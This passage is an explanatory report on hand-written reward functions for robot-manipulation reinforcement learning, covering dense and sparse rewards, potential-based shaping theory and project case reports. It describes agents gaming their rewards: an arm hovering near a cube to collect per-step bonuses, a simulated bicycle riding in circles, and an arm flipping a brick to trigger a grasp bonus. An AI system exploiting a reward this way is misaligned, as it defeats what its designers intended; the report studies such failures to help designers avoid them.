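# Hand-written reward functions in reinforcement learning: the work of tuning them, the designer errors they carry, and attempts to automate them in robot manipulation

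## What a reward function is and why people add to it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent or learner, receives a number after each action and, over many attempts, comes to favour the behaviour that earns the largest total. The formula that calculates these numbers is the reward function. Some tasks come with one, such as the score in a video game, but robot manipulation (grasping, stacking, inserting and pushing objects) does not, so a person usually writes it by hand.

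### One task and two rewards for it

*Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* implements a task in which a robot arm must pick up a cube and carry it to a marker. The task is part of ManiSkill, a simulator with a set of ready-made manipulation problems. A red cube starts somewhere in a 20-centimetre square on the table, and the marker, a green sphere, appears at a random point up to 30 centimetres above it.

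The state is the situation at one moment: the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the cube, the position of the marker. An action is a small movement of the arm or gripper. The policy is the learner's rule for choosing actions in each situation, nowadays almost always a neural network. After every action the simulator computes the next state, and the reward function turns the result into a number. One attempt from start to finish is an episode, which here lasts at most 50 steps. The learner maximises the return, the discounted sum of the rewards over the episode:

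$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R_t$$

Here *R*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. How much less depends heavily on γ. A reward of 1 on the fiftieth step adds about 0.61 to the return when γ is 0.99, and about 0.00002 when γ is 0.8.

The simplest reward for the cube task is a sparse reward, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise. Someone still has to define success. In ManiSkill's version, the cube must be within 2.5 centimetres of the marker's centre and the arm must be almost still.

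A dense reward also pays for partial progress at most steps. The one that ManiSkill supplies for this task is, in slightly tidied notation,

$$R = [1-\tanh(5d_1)] + g + g\,[1-\tanh(5d_2)] + p\,[1-\tanh(5v)]$$

with the whole sum replaced by a flat 5 on success. The distance from gripper to cube, in metres, is *d*₁, and *d*₂ is the distance from cube to marker. The arm's joint speed is *v*. The switch *g* equals 1 while the gripper holds the cube and 0 otherwise; *p* equals 1 while the cube is at the marker. The function tanh climbs from 0 and levels off at 1, so each bracket is worth 1 at zero distance (or speed) and fades towards 0 further out. In words, the arm earns something for reaching towards the cube, something for grasping it, something for bringing it near the marker, and something for coming to rest there. Lifting has no term of its own, because carrying the cube to a raised marker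 already requires it.

### The numbers a designer has to choose

Each of those terms includes a choice by the designer. The 5 inside the first tanh sets how quickly the reward falls with distance. With a 5, the reward is 0.24 when the gripper is 20 centimetres from the cube and 0.54 when it is 10 centimetres away, which gives the arm a clear incentive to approach. If the designer had written 20 instead, the rewards at those two positions would be 0.0007 and 0.04, and an arm that started far away would gain almost nothing by moving closer. With a 1, they would be 0.80 and 0.90, so the arm would collect most of the reaching reward without getting close to the cube.

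The sizes of the bonuses also have to be consistent with one another. Before success, the four terms can never add up to more than 4, so the flat 5 always gives success the highest reward. Suppose a designer sees the arm drop the cube a few times and raises the grasp bonus from 1 to 10. An arm that holds the cube just short of the marker now receives nearly 12 per step, and finishing the task would reduce that to 5. The best policy is now never to finish, so a sensible change to one number has made the reward invalid, meaning that its best policy does not do the intended task.

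No general rule fixes these values. robosuite, another library of simulated manipulation tasks, includes dense rewards for lifting a cube, stacking one cube on another, and picking up objects and placing them in bins. The stages largely match those of the cube-and-marker task, but the reward for each stage differs.

| Stage | Cube to marker | Lift | Stack | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | up to 1 | up to 1 | up to 0.25 | up to 0.1 |
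| Grasping | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Lifting | no term | 1 | 1 | 0.35 to 0.5 |
| Bringing the object to or over the goal | up to 1 | no term | up to 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
| Task complete | 5 | 2.25 | 2 | 1 |
| How the terms combine | sum | sum | highest of three groups | highest single stage |

The proportions between the rewards matter more than their overall size, since a designer can rescale a whole reward. The reward for a grasp is a quarter of the maximum reward for reaching in the lifting task, equal to it in the stacking task, and three and a half times as large in the pick-and-place task. Designers also choose how to combine the terms, as the last row of the table shows. The arm keeps its reward for earlier stages if the terms are added together, but not if only the highest stage counts.

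Penalties add more numbers to tune, because a penalty that is too small has no effect and the arm can learn to keep still if it is too large. *Support2Sim* (2026) describes training on placement tasks such as setting a banana on top of a cracker box. Its dense reward rises through approach, alignment, grasp, lift, transport, release and success, and it subtracts points for disturbing other objects, moving abruptly and letting go from a height.

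Precise tasks need more terms. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes a reward function for plugging a charger into a socket, with eight weights and six distance or angle scales. A language model wrote it, but a person writing it by hand would have to choose the same fourteen values, few of which are independent of the others.

### Why not just reward success?

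The sparse reward looks attractive because it states the task and leaves little room for mistakes. It is also practical on physical robots, where exact object positions aren't available as they are in a simulator, but a classifier can often recognise from camera images that a task is done. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) describes sparse rewards as widely used in real-world manipulation but inefficient to learn from, because no feedback arrives before the task is complete.

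The inefficiency arises because the learner improves by shifting towards its better attempts, which requires some attempts to score higher than others. At the start its actions are close to random, and a random arm has to reach the cube, close on it, lift it, carry it to the marker and stop there, all within 50 steps, before it receives its first reward of 1. Until then every episode returns 0, so an arm that carries the cube to within three centimetres of the marker scores the same as one that never touches the cube. *Beyond Pixels* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for physical robots, likewise states that a binary signal provides little gradient for exploration.

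Lee and colleagues measured the gap on 12 of ManiSkill's tabletop tasks, training with the same algorithm throughout and repeating each run from three random starting points. Policies trained on the sparse reward succeeded in 17% of attempts on average. Policies trained on each task's reference reward, the hand-written dense reward that ships with a benchmark task, succeeded in 74%. This is about as direct an answer as exists to the question of why people add to a reward. (It also leaves the hand-written rewards failing about a quarter of the time, on tasks whose designers had every opportunity to tune them.)

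Dense rewards do not always outperform sparse ones, though. *AlphaNIST* (2026) reports the opposite for robot assembly, in a set-up that runs up to 256,000 copies of the simulation in parallel. At that scale, the binary reward led to 97.4% success and the dense reward to 77.4%. The binary reward was already ahead with about a thousand copies, at 38.6% against roughly 12%. The choice of starting situations probably explains part of the result. The researchers drew them from a chosen distribution, and when they drew them uniformly instead, success at the largest scale fell to 84.3% with the binary reward and 34.3% with the dense one. With enough experience and helpful starting points, a learner will succeed by chance often enough to learn from those successes. The comparison also covers only one dense reward, and a better-tuned one might have closed some of the gap. Still, the result is evidence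 against the general claim that sparse rewards do not work for contact-heavy manipulation.

Most projects cannot run that much simulation for the task at hand, so they supplement the reward that states the task with rewards that guide learning. This is called reward shaping. One restricted form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged, but the bonuses in the table above generally do not take that form.

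### The reward design problem

The task metric is the measure by which the designer judges the trained policy, such as the share of attempts that succeed. It differs from the reward, even when the two look alike. Someone who wants a robot arm to move a cube cares whether the cube arrives, not how much return the arm collects. *Support2Sim* uses both measures to choose among the versions of the policy saved during training. It keeps the one with the highest success rate and uses the dense return only to break ties.

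The formal version of this distinction goes back to Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They called the designer's measure "fitness", by analogy with evolution, and defined the optimal reward as the one under which a given agent achieves the highest expected fitness. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives the problem in the form that recent work uses:

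$$R^{*} \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right]$$

The learning procedure 𝒜 uses a candidate reward *R* to train a policy in environment *M*, and the task metric *F* scores that policy. If *F* is the success rate, eight successes in ten test episodes give a score of 0.8. Training involves chance, so the same reward can lead to different scores. The reward design problem is therefore to find, among the rewards under consideration, one with the highest expected score.

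Singh and colleagues showed by experiment that rewarding only success, *F*, can produce less success than a reward that includes something outside the goal. They used a small simulated grid, far simpler than any robot task, in which an agent had to find food and water. Fitness went up by one for every time step on which the agent was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness directly, but a thirsty agent could not eat. The researchers tested every one of 3,240 reward functions, each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps. Many produced higher fitness than the best reward based only on hunger, and all of those penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow band around that value helped, so a modest error in the size of the penalty could remove the benefit. Some rewards that made relief from thirst too valuable led the agent to drink enough but eat too little.

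Under this formula, a reward is good or bad only relative to a learner and an environment, so a reward tuned with one algorithm may not work with another. The only sure way to score a candidate reward is to train a policy on it, which took 50 million simulated steps per candidate in Lee and colleagues' tabletop experiments. Someone also has to choose *F*, and that choice can miss bad behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an arm that lifts and holds a cube as instructed but jerks repeatedly, which would still count as a perfect result if *F* were the success rate.

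### Two complaints about writing rewards by hand

One complaint about hand-written rewards is the labour they take. Designers usually work by trial and error. They write a reward, train on it, watch the result, change the reward and repeat. Lee and colleagues call this process slow and brittle, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joke name for it, "graduate student descent". *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that plays the video game Doom. Its designer has to put a number on picking up an object, shooting, losing health and losing ammunition. There are no instructions for choosing those numbers, so the designer will most likely go through many versions before one works.

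The other complaint is that turning knowledge into numbers can introduce human error into the trained behaviour. A designer may know that an arm should grasp the cube before moving it, but have no sound basis for deciding that a grasp is worth 0.35. Hu and colleagues write in their abstract that turning human knowledge into reward values is "often imperfect due to reasons such as human cognitive bias".

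In psychology, a cognitive bias is an error of judgement in a predictable direction, and researchers establish one by comparing many people's judgements with a standard. Hu and colleagues did not do this, and their argument did not require it. They recruited no participants and cited no psychological research. In their introduction, they call the choice of numbers subjective and add that a designer who is not an expert at Doom may have unreliable knowledge to begin with; later they refer to "human cognitive error". Their use of "cognitive bias" therefore covers arbitrary choices, ignorance of the task and mistakes in turning knowledge into numbers.

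The paper contributes an algorithm that learns how far to rely on a given shaping reward, and the researchers tested it with bad rewards they supplied themselves. On a pole-balancing task, one reward penalised the agent for bringing the pole closer to upright, and another consisted of random numbers. For simulated walking and swimming robots, they borrowed a term from earlier work that favours low joint torque, which can conflict with moving well. None of these tasks is manipulation, and the experiments did not measure human error, because a deliberately reversed sign does not show what mistakes designers make when they are trying to get the reward right.

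In this report, designer bias means a systematic error that people make when turning knowledge of a task into reward numbers. For example, most engineers might set the rewards for intermediate steps too high across many tasks. More rounds of tuning by the same people might not remove this bias, whereas the next round may correct a single mistake, such as one engineer setting one grasp bonus too high.

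Different kinds of evidence bear on the two complaints. Formal analysis can prove how an added reward affects the best policy, regardless of who wrote it or why. Project reports, surveys and audits record what designers do in practice but seldom record their reasons. A controlled study with human participants is needed to trace an error to the way people reason. Tests of design tools and automatic methods can show whether a different procedure produces better policies, at least on the tasks the researchers tried.

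## Formal analysis: when added rewards change the best behaviour

The rewards that designers add to guide learning can change which behaviour is best. For a small enough task, one can check this by calculating each behaviour's return.

### Hovering or placing

Take a cube task with round numbers. An episode lasts 200 steps. The arm receives 0.1 for every step on which its gripper is near the cube, and 10 for placing the cube at the marker, which ends the episode. Suppose one arm reaches the cube at step 20 and hovers beside it until time runs out, while another also arrives at step 20 but places the cube at step 50. Their returns are

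$$G_{\text{hover}}=\sum_{t=20}^{199}0.1\,\gamma^{t}, \qquad G_{\text{place}}=\sum_{t=20}^{49}0.1\,\gamma^{t}+10\,\gamma^{50}$$

Without discounting (γ = 1), hovering has a return of 18 and placing has a return of 3 + 10 = 13, so the arm that never does the task has the higher return. With γ = 0.99, placing has the higher return, about 8.2 compared with about 6.8 for hovering, because most of the reward for hovering arrives late and is heavily discounted.

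An arm that places the cube at step 50 of a 200-step episode gives up 150 further rewards of 0.1. Without discounting, the bonus for placing therefore has to exceed 15 to make placing the better choice, or 35 if the episode lasts 400 steps. Discounting limits the return from hovering, since even an endless stream of 0.1 per step adds up to only 0.1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 that limit is 10, the same as the bonus, so placing gives the higher return however long the episode lasts. At γ = 0.995 the limit is 20, and in a 200-step episode hovering again gives the higher return, 10.8 compared with 10.3 for placing.

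The designer who picks weights of 0.1 and 10 is probably thinking about grippers and cubes, not the episode length or the discount factor. Those may come from the simulator and the learning algorithm's default settings, and a colleague may change either one to make training faster or more stable. That change can make the same two weights wrong, even though no one has edited the reward.

An arm that could count steps would earn more than either behaviour by hovering until the last moment and then placing the cube, for a return of about 28 without discounting. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. One-time bonuses for milestones don't build up, but they can still change which behaviour is best. For example, a single large bonus for lifting the cube to a certain height would make the arm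 lift it that high even when the marker is close to the table.

### Bonuses that the arm has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of added reward that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state *s* a score Φ(*s*), called its potential, which can be any function of the state. When the arm moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives, on top of the task reward,

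$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The arm gets a bonus when the potential rises and loses it again when the potential falls. Ng and colleagues proved that adding *F* does not change which policies are best.

The proof consists of adding up the bonuses over an episode. The first two contribute

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma\,[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_0)$$

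The potential of the middle state cancels. It was a gain on arrival and becomes an equal loss on departure, once discounting has done its work. The same happens at every later step. Writing *F*ₜ for the bonus at step *t*, the whole sum over an episode of *T* steps collapses to

$$F_0+\gamma F_1+\gamma^{2}F_2+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}F_{T-1} = -\Phi(s_0)+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$$

When the episode ends with a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. This term depends only on where the arm started, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the policies' ranking stays the same.

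Because the cancellation holds on every path, it also holds on average when outcomes are random. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) point out in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* that it therefore covers agents that see only part of the state, as robots with cameras usually do. Klassen (2016) observes in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. A policy whose return is 0.5 short of the best with shaping is also 0.5 short without it.

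In the cube task, the 0.1 per step can be replaced with a potential of 12 near the cube and 0 elsewhere. The 12 is deliberately larger than the placing bonus. Without discounting, the arm gains 12 when it reaches the cube, gains nothing while it hovers, and loses 12 when the episode ends, so the added rewards cancel. The table gives the returns under each scheme.

| Added reward | Hover, γ = 1 | Place, γ = 1 | Hover, γ = 0.99 | Place, γ = 0.99 |
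|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.05 |
| 0.1 per step near the cube | 18 | 13 | 6.8 | 8.2 |
| The same, in 400-step episodes | 38 | 13 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| Potential of 12 near the cube, zero at the end | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.05 |
| The same potential, still 12 when time runs out | 12 | 10 | 1.6 | 6.05 |

In the last row, the designer has forgotten to set the potential to zero at the time limit. The hovering arm therefore keeps its 12 and, without discounting, scores higher than the arm that does the task. In a review of the theory, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) attributes the rule that the potential must be zero at the end to later work by Grześ (2017) rather than to the original theorem, which concerned tasks without episodes.

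In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) set the potential to zero at time limits as well as at natural endings. Khabibullaev and Dandekar instead leave the potential in place at the time limit and accept a small error, which is at most about 4% of the largest potential in their 324-step episodes with γ = 0.99.

### Loops that pay

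An added reward creates a positive reward cycle if it lets the agent return to where it started with a net gain in reward. The best-known example comes from Randløv and Alstrøm, who trained a simulated bicycle in 1998. In the passage that Klassen quotes, they describe rewarding the agent for progress towards the goal without penalising it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

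Klassen illustrates the problem with a short row of positions and a goal at the right-hand end. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move to the right, moving right and then back left gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, repeating this round trip enough times gives more reward than reaching the goal. Assigning successive positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 fixes this. Moving right still adds 3, but moving left now subtracts 3, so the round trip totals −2, as it did without the added rewards.

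Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the difference on a simulated agent navigating a small grid, not on a manipulation task. One bonus rewarded the agent for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal but did not penalise it for moving away. They calculated that moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares forever would give a discounted total of about 2, roughly what the agent could get by reaching the goal. None of the 20 runs with this bonus learned the task, and the trained agents moved in loops in almost every test episode. When the researchers supplied the same distance information as a potential, 17 of 20 runs learned the task.

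Ng and colleagues also showed the converse of the theorem, that any other kind of added reward may lead to worse policies unless one assumes something further about the task. Loops through the states give the intuition. Without discounting, an added reward is a difference of potentials exactly when it sums to zero around every loop. If it does not, one can construct a task in which the surplus or deficit around some loop determines the best policy.

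Bahrpeyma notes that the converse means only that no other form of shaping is safe for every possible task, though people sometimes take it to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based. The reward of 0.1 per step near the cube is not potential-based, but at γ = 0.99 it does not change whether hovering or placing is better. That result depends on the particular numbers, so someone has to check it again whenever they change.

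### What the guarantee leaves to the designer

The theorem holds for any potential, even an incorrect one, as *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states. A designer could give the highest potential to states far from the cube, and the best policy would still be to pick the cube up, although the arm would have a harder time discovering that policy.

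Potential-based shaping also does not correct errors in the task reward. If the success test checks only that the cube is at the marker, and the arm learns to throw the cube through that point, shaping preserves the throwing just as it would preserve careful placement. Müller and Kudenko write that the incentive to finish in a goal state has to come from the original reward, because this shaping cannot create it.

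Speed of learning is the largest gap, and Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains where it comes from. Many learning algorithms keep a table of Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward that follows each action in each state. After every step the algorithm corrects the relevant entry by a fraction of its error. With shaping, the error is

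$$r + \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Now take a second learner that receives no shaping but starts with Φ(*s*) already added to every entry for state *s*. Its error is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')] - [Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)]$$

The two expressions are equal, so learners given the same experience make identical corrections, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ(*s*). This difference is the same for all actions in a state, so it does not affect the usual rules for choosing actions, which depend only on which entries are higher and by how much.

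A potential therefore amounts to the designer's initial guess at each state's value, which experience then overwrites. The ideal guess is the state's true value under the best policy. Wiewiora cites earlier results showing that, in tasks with a goal to reach, initial values that are too low can make learning time grow exponentially with the size of the problem, whereas optimistic values keep it polynomial in a deterministic environment. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

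Even the ideal potential can fail if the Q-values are poorly initialised. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid a potential equal to the true values. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the learner failed to converge within 100,000 training steps. When they started at 0, it converged fast but was slow to settle down, and changing the starting value by 0.01 fixed that. Müller and Kudenko recommend adding a suitable constant to the potential, which doesn't affect the theory but changes the early rewards.

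They also identify a problem with potentials that vary smoothly, such as those based on distance. If the potential is positive, a step that raises it by a fraction smaller than (1 − γ)/γ receives a negative bonus. At γ = 0.99 that fraction is about 1%, so an arm that moves slowly towards the cube may lose reward for moving in the right direction. The arm recovers the loss by the end of the episode, but a learner early in training responds to individual steps.

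Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured how much the choice of potential matters on a grid with a line of lava across it and a single gap. They compared straight-line distance to the goal with the length of the shortest walkable path. By the end of training, agents with the path-based potential succeeded in 93% of test episodes, agents with no shaping in 76%, and agents with the straight-line potential in 61%. The path-based potential also led to significantly faster learning than the straight-line one. (Its advantage over no shaping was borderline, and the straight-line potential did not differ reliably from no shaping.)

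Setting the potential to zero at the end of every episode had a side effect in the same experiment. Both potentials rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but falling into lava also ended the episode, so lava had a potential of 0 too. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gave a bonus of about 0.5 for stepping into lava and about 0.12 for the best step forward. The bonuses cancel over a whole episode, so dying brings no net gain, but agents trained with the straight-line potential still died in 53% of early training episodes, against 23% without shaping. A manipulation task that ends when the cube falls off the table would have the same flaw if the potentials were negative.

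On an easier grid without lava, and with a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the path-based potential never learned, whereas all 10 runs without shaping learned. The researchers suspected that the cause was the small bonus a negative potential gives an agent for standing still. They added a constant that turned this bonus into a penalty, but 2 of 10 runs still failed, and the failure remains unexplained.

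### Potentials that depend on actions or change over time

Designers sometimes know more about actions than about states, for example that closing the gripper is a good idea when the cube is between its fingers. Hu and colleagues list two extensions of the basic form. One attaches the potential to a state and an action together:

$$F(s,a,s',a') = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$$

The sum still telescopes, leaving −Φ(*s*₀, *a*₀), which depends on the first action and can therefore change which first action is best. Bahrpeyma notes that sound versions therefore have to modify how the learner selects actions rather than the reward.

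The other extension lets the potential change during training, so that a designer or a program can improve it. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this also leaves the best policies unchanged, provided that the potential a state has when the agent arrives is also the one used when the agent leaves. This condition is easy to break in practice. Many algorithms store and reuse old experience, and if the program updates the arrival potential of a stored step but not the departure potential, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma adds that updating both restores the cancellation but gives the learner a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem does not cover how well the learner handles them.

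More recent work has looked for safe additions outside the potential-based form. Generalized Reward Matching, from 2024, can add almost any bonus as long as it subtracts the full amount before the episode ends. ADOPS, a 2025 method, drops that requirement and uses the learner's value estimates to correct any bonus that would make a worse action look better. According to Bahrpeyma, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where earlier corrections did no better than training without bonuses. Its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy, and results from a video game may not carry over to a robot arm.

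### A weaker promise, tested on pushing and picking

Robot designers often care much more about where the object ends up than about whether it took the best possible route. In *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021) therefore proposed a weaker guarantee, which allows added rewards to change the best policy as long as the new policy leads to the same final states as the original after a finite time.

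In the simplest case the task reward is 1 for every step spent in the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The designer may replace the zeros with any reward up to some limit Δ below 1, and the guarantee holds if the discount factor is high enough. To see why, suppose the arm can reach the goal region by step *t*₀ and stay there. Even if it earns nothing on the way, its return is γ^(*t*₀−1)/(1 − γ). An arm that stays outside for ever earns at most Δ/(1 − γ). Going to the goal is better whenever

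$$\gamma^{\,t_0-1} > \Delta$$

With Δ = 0.8 and 20 steps to the goal, γ must exceed 0.988. This is a worst case, and the requirement does not apply if the reward rises at every step.

ManiSkill's cube reward has nearly this shape, with 5 on success and at most 4 before it, which corresponds to a Δ of 0.8. But the argument requires the arm to keep receiving the 5 after it succeeds, and the reward formula does not specify whether the episode continues after success. If success ended the episode, the arm would receive the 5 only once, whereas holding the cube just short of the marker gives nearly 3 per step, so two such steps would already total more than 5.

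Schubert and colleagues compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated task in which a robot pushes a box to a target. The robot moved at random on 10% of steps. They rewarded it for staying close to a rough, hand-written plan and advancing along it, though it could not follow the plan exactly. They trained 40 agents with each method and counted an agent as successful only if the box's final distance from the target, averaged over 30 test runs, was within a set limit. Some agents trained using the shaping with the weaker guarantee met this standard after about 300 episodes. No agent trained with potential-based shaping or without shaping met it after 1,500 episodes. The methods ranked in the same order on further pushing tasks and on a pick-and-place task in which the gripper attached to the object on contact.

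They attribute the gap to the agent losing a potential-based bonus when it leaves a useful position. It ends up with no net reward, so it learns little from having been there, whereas a reward it keeps can still affect what it learns. A higher discount factor might have narrowed the gap, however. The experiments used γ = 0.9, and by Müller and Kudenko's formula any step that raised the potential by less than about 11% would then have received a negative bonus.

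The best choice of potential also differed between the pushing tasks. In an easy version, the distance from box to target worked best, whichever kind of shaping the researchers used. In a harder version, the robot had to go around the box before it could push, and potential-based shaping by distance alone failed. The plan-based potential did better because it included information about the route.

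### When shaping provably saves experience

The results so far concern which policies are best. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) studied when a designer's knowledge is guaranteed to reduce the experience a learner needs. They measured this by regret, the total return a learner loses during training compared with following the best policy from the start.

In this analysis, the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(*s*) of how much reward the learner can still earn from each state. The estimate may be wrong, but the true value must never be more than β times as large. The learner explores less in states with low estimates and caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(*s*). Once this cap shows that an action is worse than the alternatives, the learner stops taking it and never again visits states reachable only through that action.

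Leaving out logarithmic factors and terms that grow slowly, the regret after *T* episodes of *H* steps is at most of the order

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where |*A*| is the number of actions and |*S*remain| the number of states that the estimate could not rule out. A standard bound has the number of all states in that place. If the estimate rules out half of them, this part of the bound falls by about 29%, and if it rules out 99%, it falls by a factor of 10. Shaping therefore helps most when a task offers many ways to waste time and the designer's knowledge excludes most of them.

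Results in simulated mazes were consistent with this analysis. Shaping helped a lot in a maze where the learner started in the middle and half the corridors led away from the goal. It helped much less in a single corridor, where there were no other corridors to rule out. Moderate errors in the estimates (β of 1.2 or 1.5) made little difference, but very large ones slowed learning.

This does not prove that hand-written bonuses save time. The learner in the analysis does not add the estimate to its reward, whereas a designer adds 0.1 per step near the cube. It also works with a finite set of states, which a real arm does not have. The estimates in the simulations were the true values multiplied by random factors, so they do not represent the errors that people make.

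*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) works out a small constructed problem exactly, with two numbers *n*₁ and *n*₂ setting its size. With the task reward alone, the expected cost of learning is at least 2^*n*₁ − 1. Adding an exploration bonus, which rewards trying new actions, reduces it to *n*₁(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2), and combining that bonus with a shaping reward reduces it to at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2. If both numbers are 20, the three figures are over a million, 840 and 42. The shaping reward carries useful information only after the first success, so the agent needs the exploration bonus to reach that success.

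Other recent work studies how to obtain a good estimate. Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, objects that Gupta and colleagues assume a sufficiently accurate estimate in advance, and seeks a principled way to learn one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) proves a regret bound for potentials computed from recorded behaviour, even when an unrecorded factor influenced both the actions and their results. If these methods carry over to robots, designers would no longer have to supply these estimates themselves.

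### What the mathematics can establish about designers

A calculation can identify what a designer would have needed to know to avoid an invalid reward. For the hovering arm, that was the episode length, the discount factor and the time needed to place the cube. The calculation cannot show how often designers make such mistakes or whether they tend to err in the same direction, and the bicycle that rode in circles is evidence of only one team's mistake.

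The guarantee for potential-based shaping also covers few of the rewards that people write. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use this kind of shaping and mostly rely on heuristic rewards that may change the best policy. If a designer does use it, misjudging an intermediate state can no longer redirect the arm to the wrong goal, but it can still slow learning. Because training budgets are finite, the arm may still fail at the task.

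## Project reports, a survey and an audit: how rewards are tuned in practice

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) report that they trained a simulated bicycle to stay upright and to steer to a distant goal. The bicycle rode in circles under a first draft of the reward function, in what they call "our first experiments" in the passage that Klassen quotes. The theorem that explains the fault in general was published a year later.

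We know about this mistake because two researchers chose to publish it alongside a success. Most designers who find such a fault probably fix it without reporting it, and faults that go unnoticed are never reported.

### A brick-stacking arm and its reward terms

*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) gives one of the fuller accounts of reward tuning in manipulation. The researchers trained a simulated arm with a three-fingered gripper to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. Their finished reward had five components.

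| What the component measures | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingertips inside a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1 |
| Distance from fingertips to first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| While holding the brick, its distance from the stacking position | 0.25 to 0.5 |

They tried four combinations of these components and trained 10 agents per condition. With the reward for stacking alone, no agent learned the task. Adding a bonus for grasping taught the arm to grasp, but slowly. Adding a reward for reaching as well made it learn to grasp much sooner, but it still never stacked. The arm stacked only with the full set, which also rewards it for carrying the brick towards its place.

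While developing that set, the researchers saw three unintended behaviours. In one, the rewards for reaching and grasping produced a grip unsuitable for stacking. The table shows why, since no component for reaching or grasping depends on how the fingers hold the brick.

In another, the arm grasped the brick but did not stack it, because the grasping reward stopped before the stacking reward began. The final reward values suggest that the arm failed to learn the better behavior, not that the reward favored holding the brick. An arm that holds the brick for 130 steps at 0.25 per step collects 32.5. An arm that completes the stack by step 40 and receives 1 for each remaining step collects 110 from those steps alone. Popov and colleagues treat a return above 100 as the sign of a policy that stacks reliably, so the stacking reward must repeat. Without discounting, stacking is far better, even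 after a few steps with no reward in between. But an arm that has never completed a stack has experienced only the loss of the grasping reward. This diagnosis is plausible but uncertain, because the values may have been different when the problem occurred.

In the third behaviour, which became famous, the arm flipped the brick over and collected the grasping bonus without grasping anything. Popov and colleagues had awarded the bonus when the brick was 3 centimetres above the table, assuming that the gripper must then be holding it. But they measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, and flipping it over was enough to raise that point to 3 centimetres.

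DeepMind (2020) retold the story in an article on specification gaming, which means satisfying the stated objective without achieving what the designer wanted. In that version, the arm received a reward for the height of the brick's bottom face. A reply in the online discussion *specification gaming the flip side of ai ingenuity*, apparently from one of the article's authors, corrects this to a fixed bonus once the bottom face was above 3 centimetres, which also fits the table in the original paper. This detail, missing from the retelling, changes the explanation of the failure. If the reward had grown with height, lifting the brick would have earned more than flipping it, so the arm would have had some incentive to progress from flipping to lifting. With a fixed bonus, flipping earns just as much as lifting and is easier.

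Popov and colleagues write that a suitable reward for a task with several stages is often not obvious and may take considerable effort and experimentation, and that a small mistake can stop learning completely. As an alternative to shaping the reward, they started episodes at random points along the successful movements of an already trained controller. The reward for stacking alone was then sufficient, and all the agents learned the task within a million steps. This method avoids the work of shaping but requires a controller or human demonstrator that can already do the task.

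### Three boxes and seven weights

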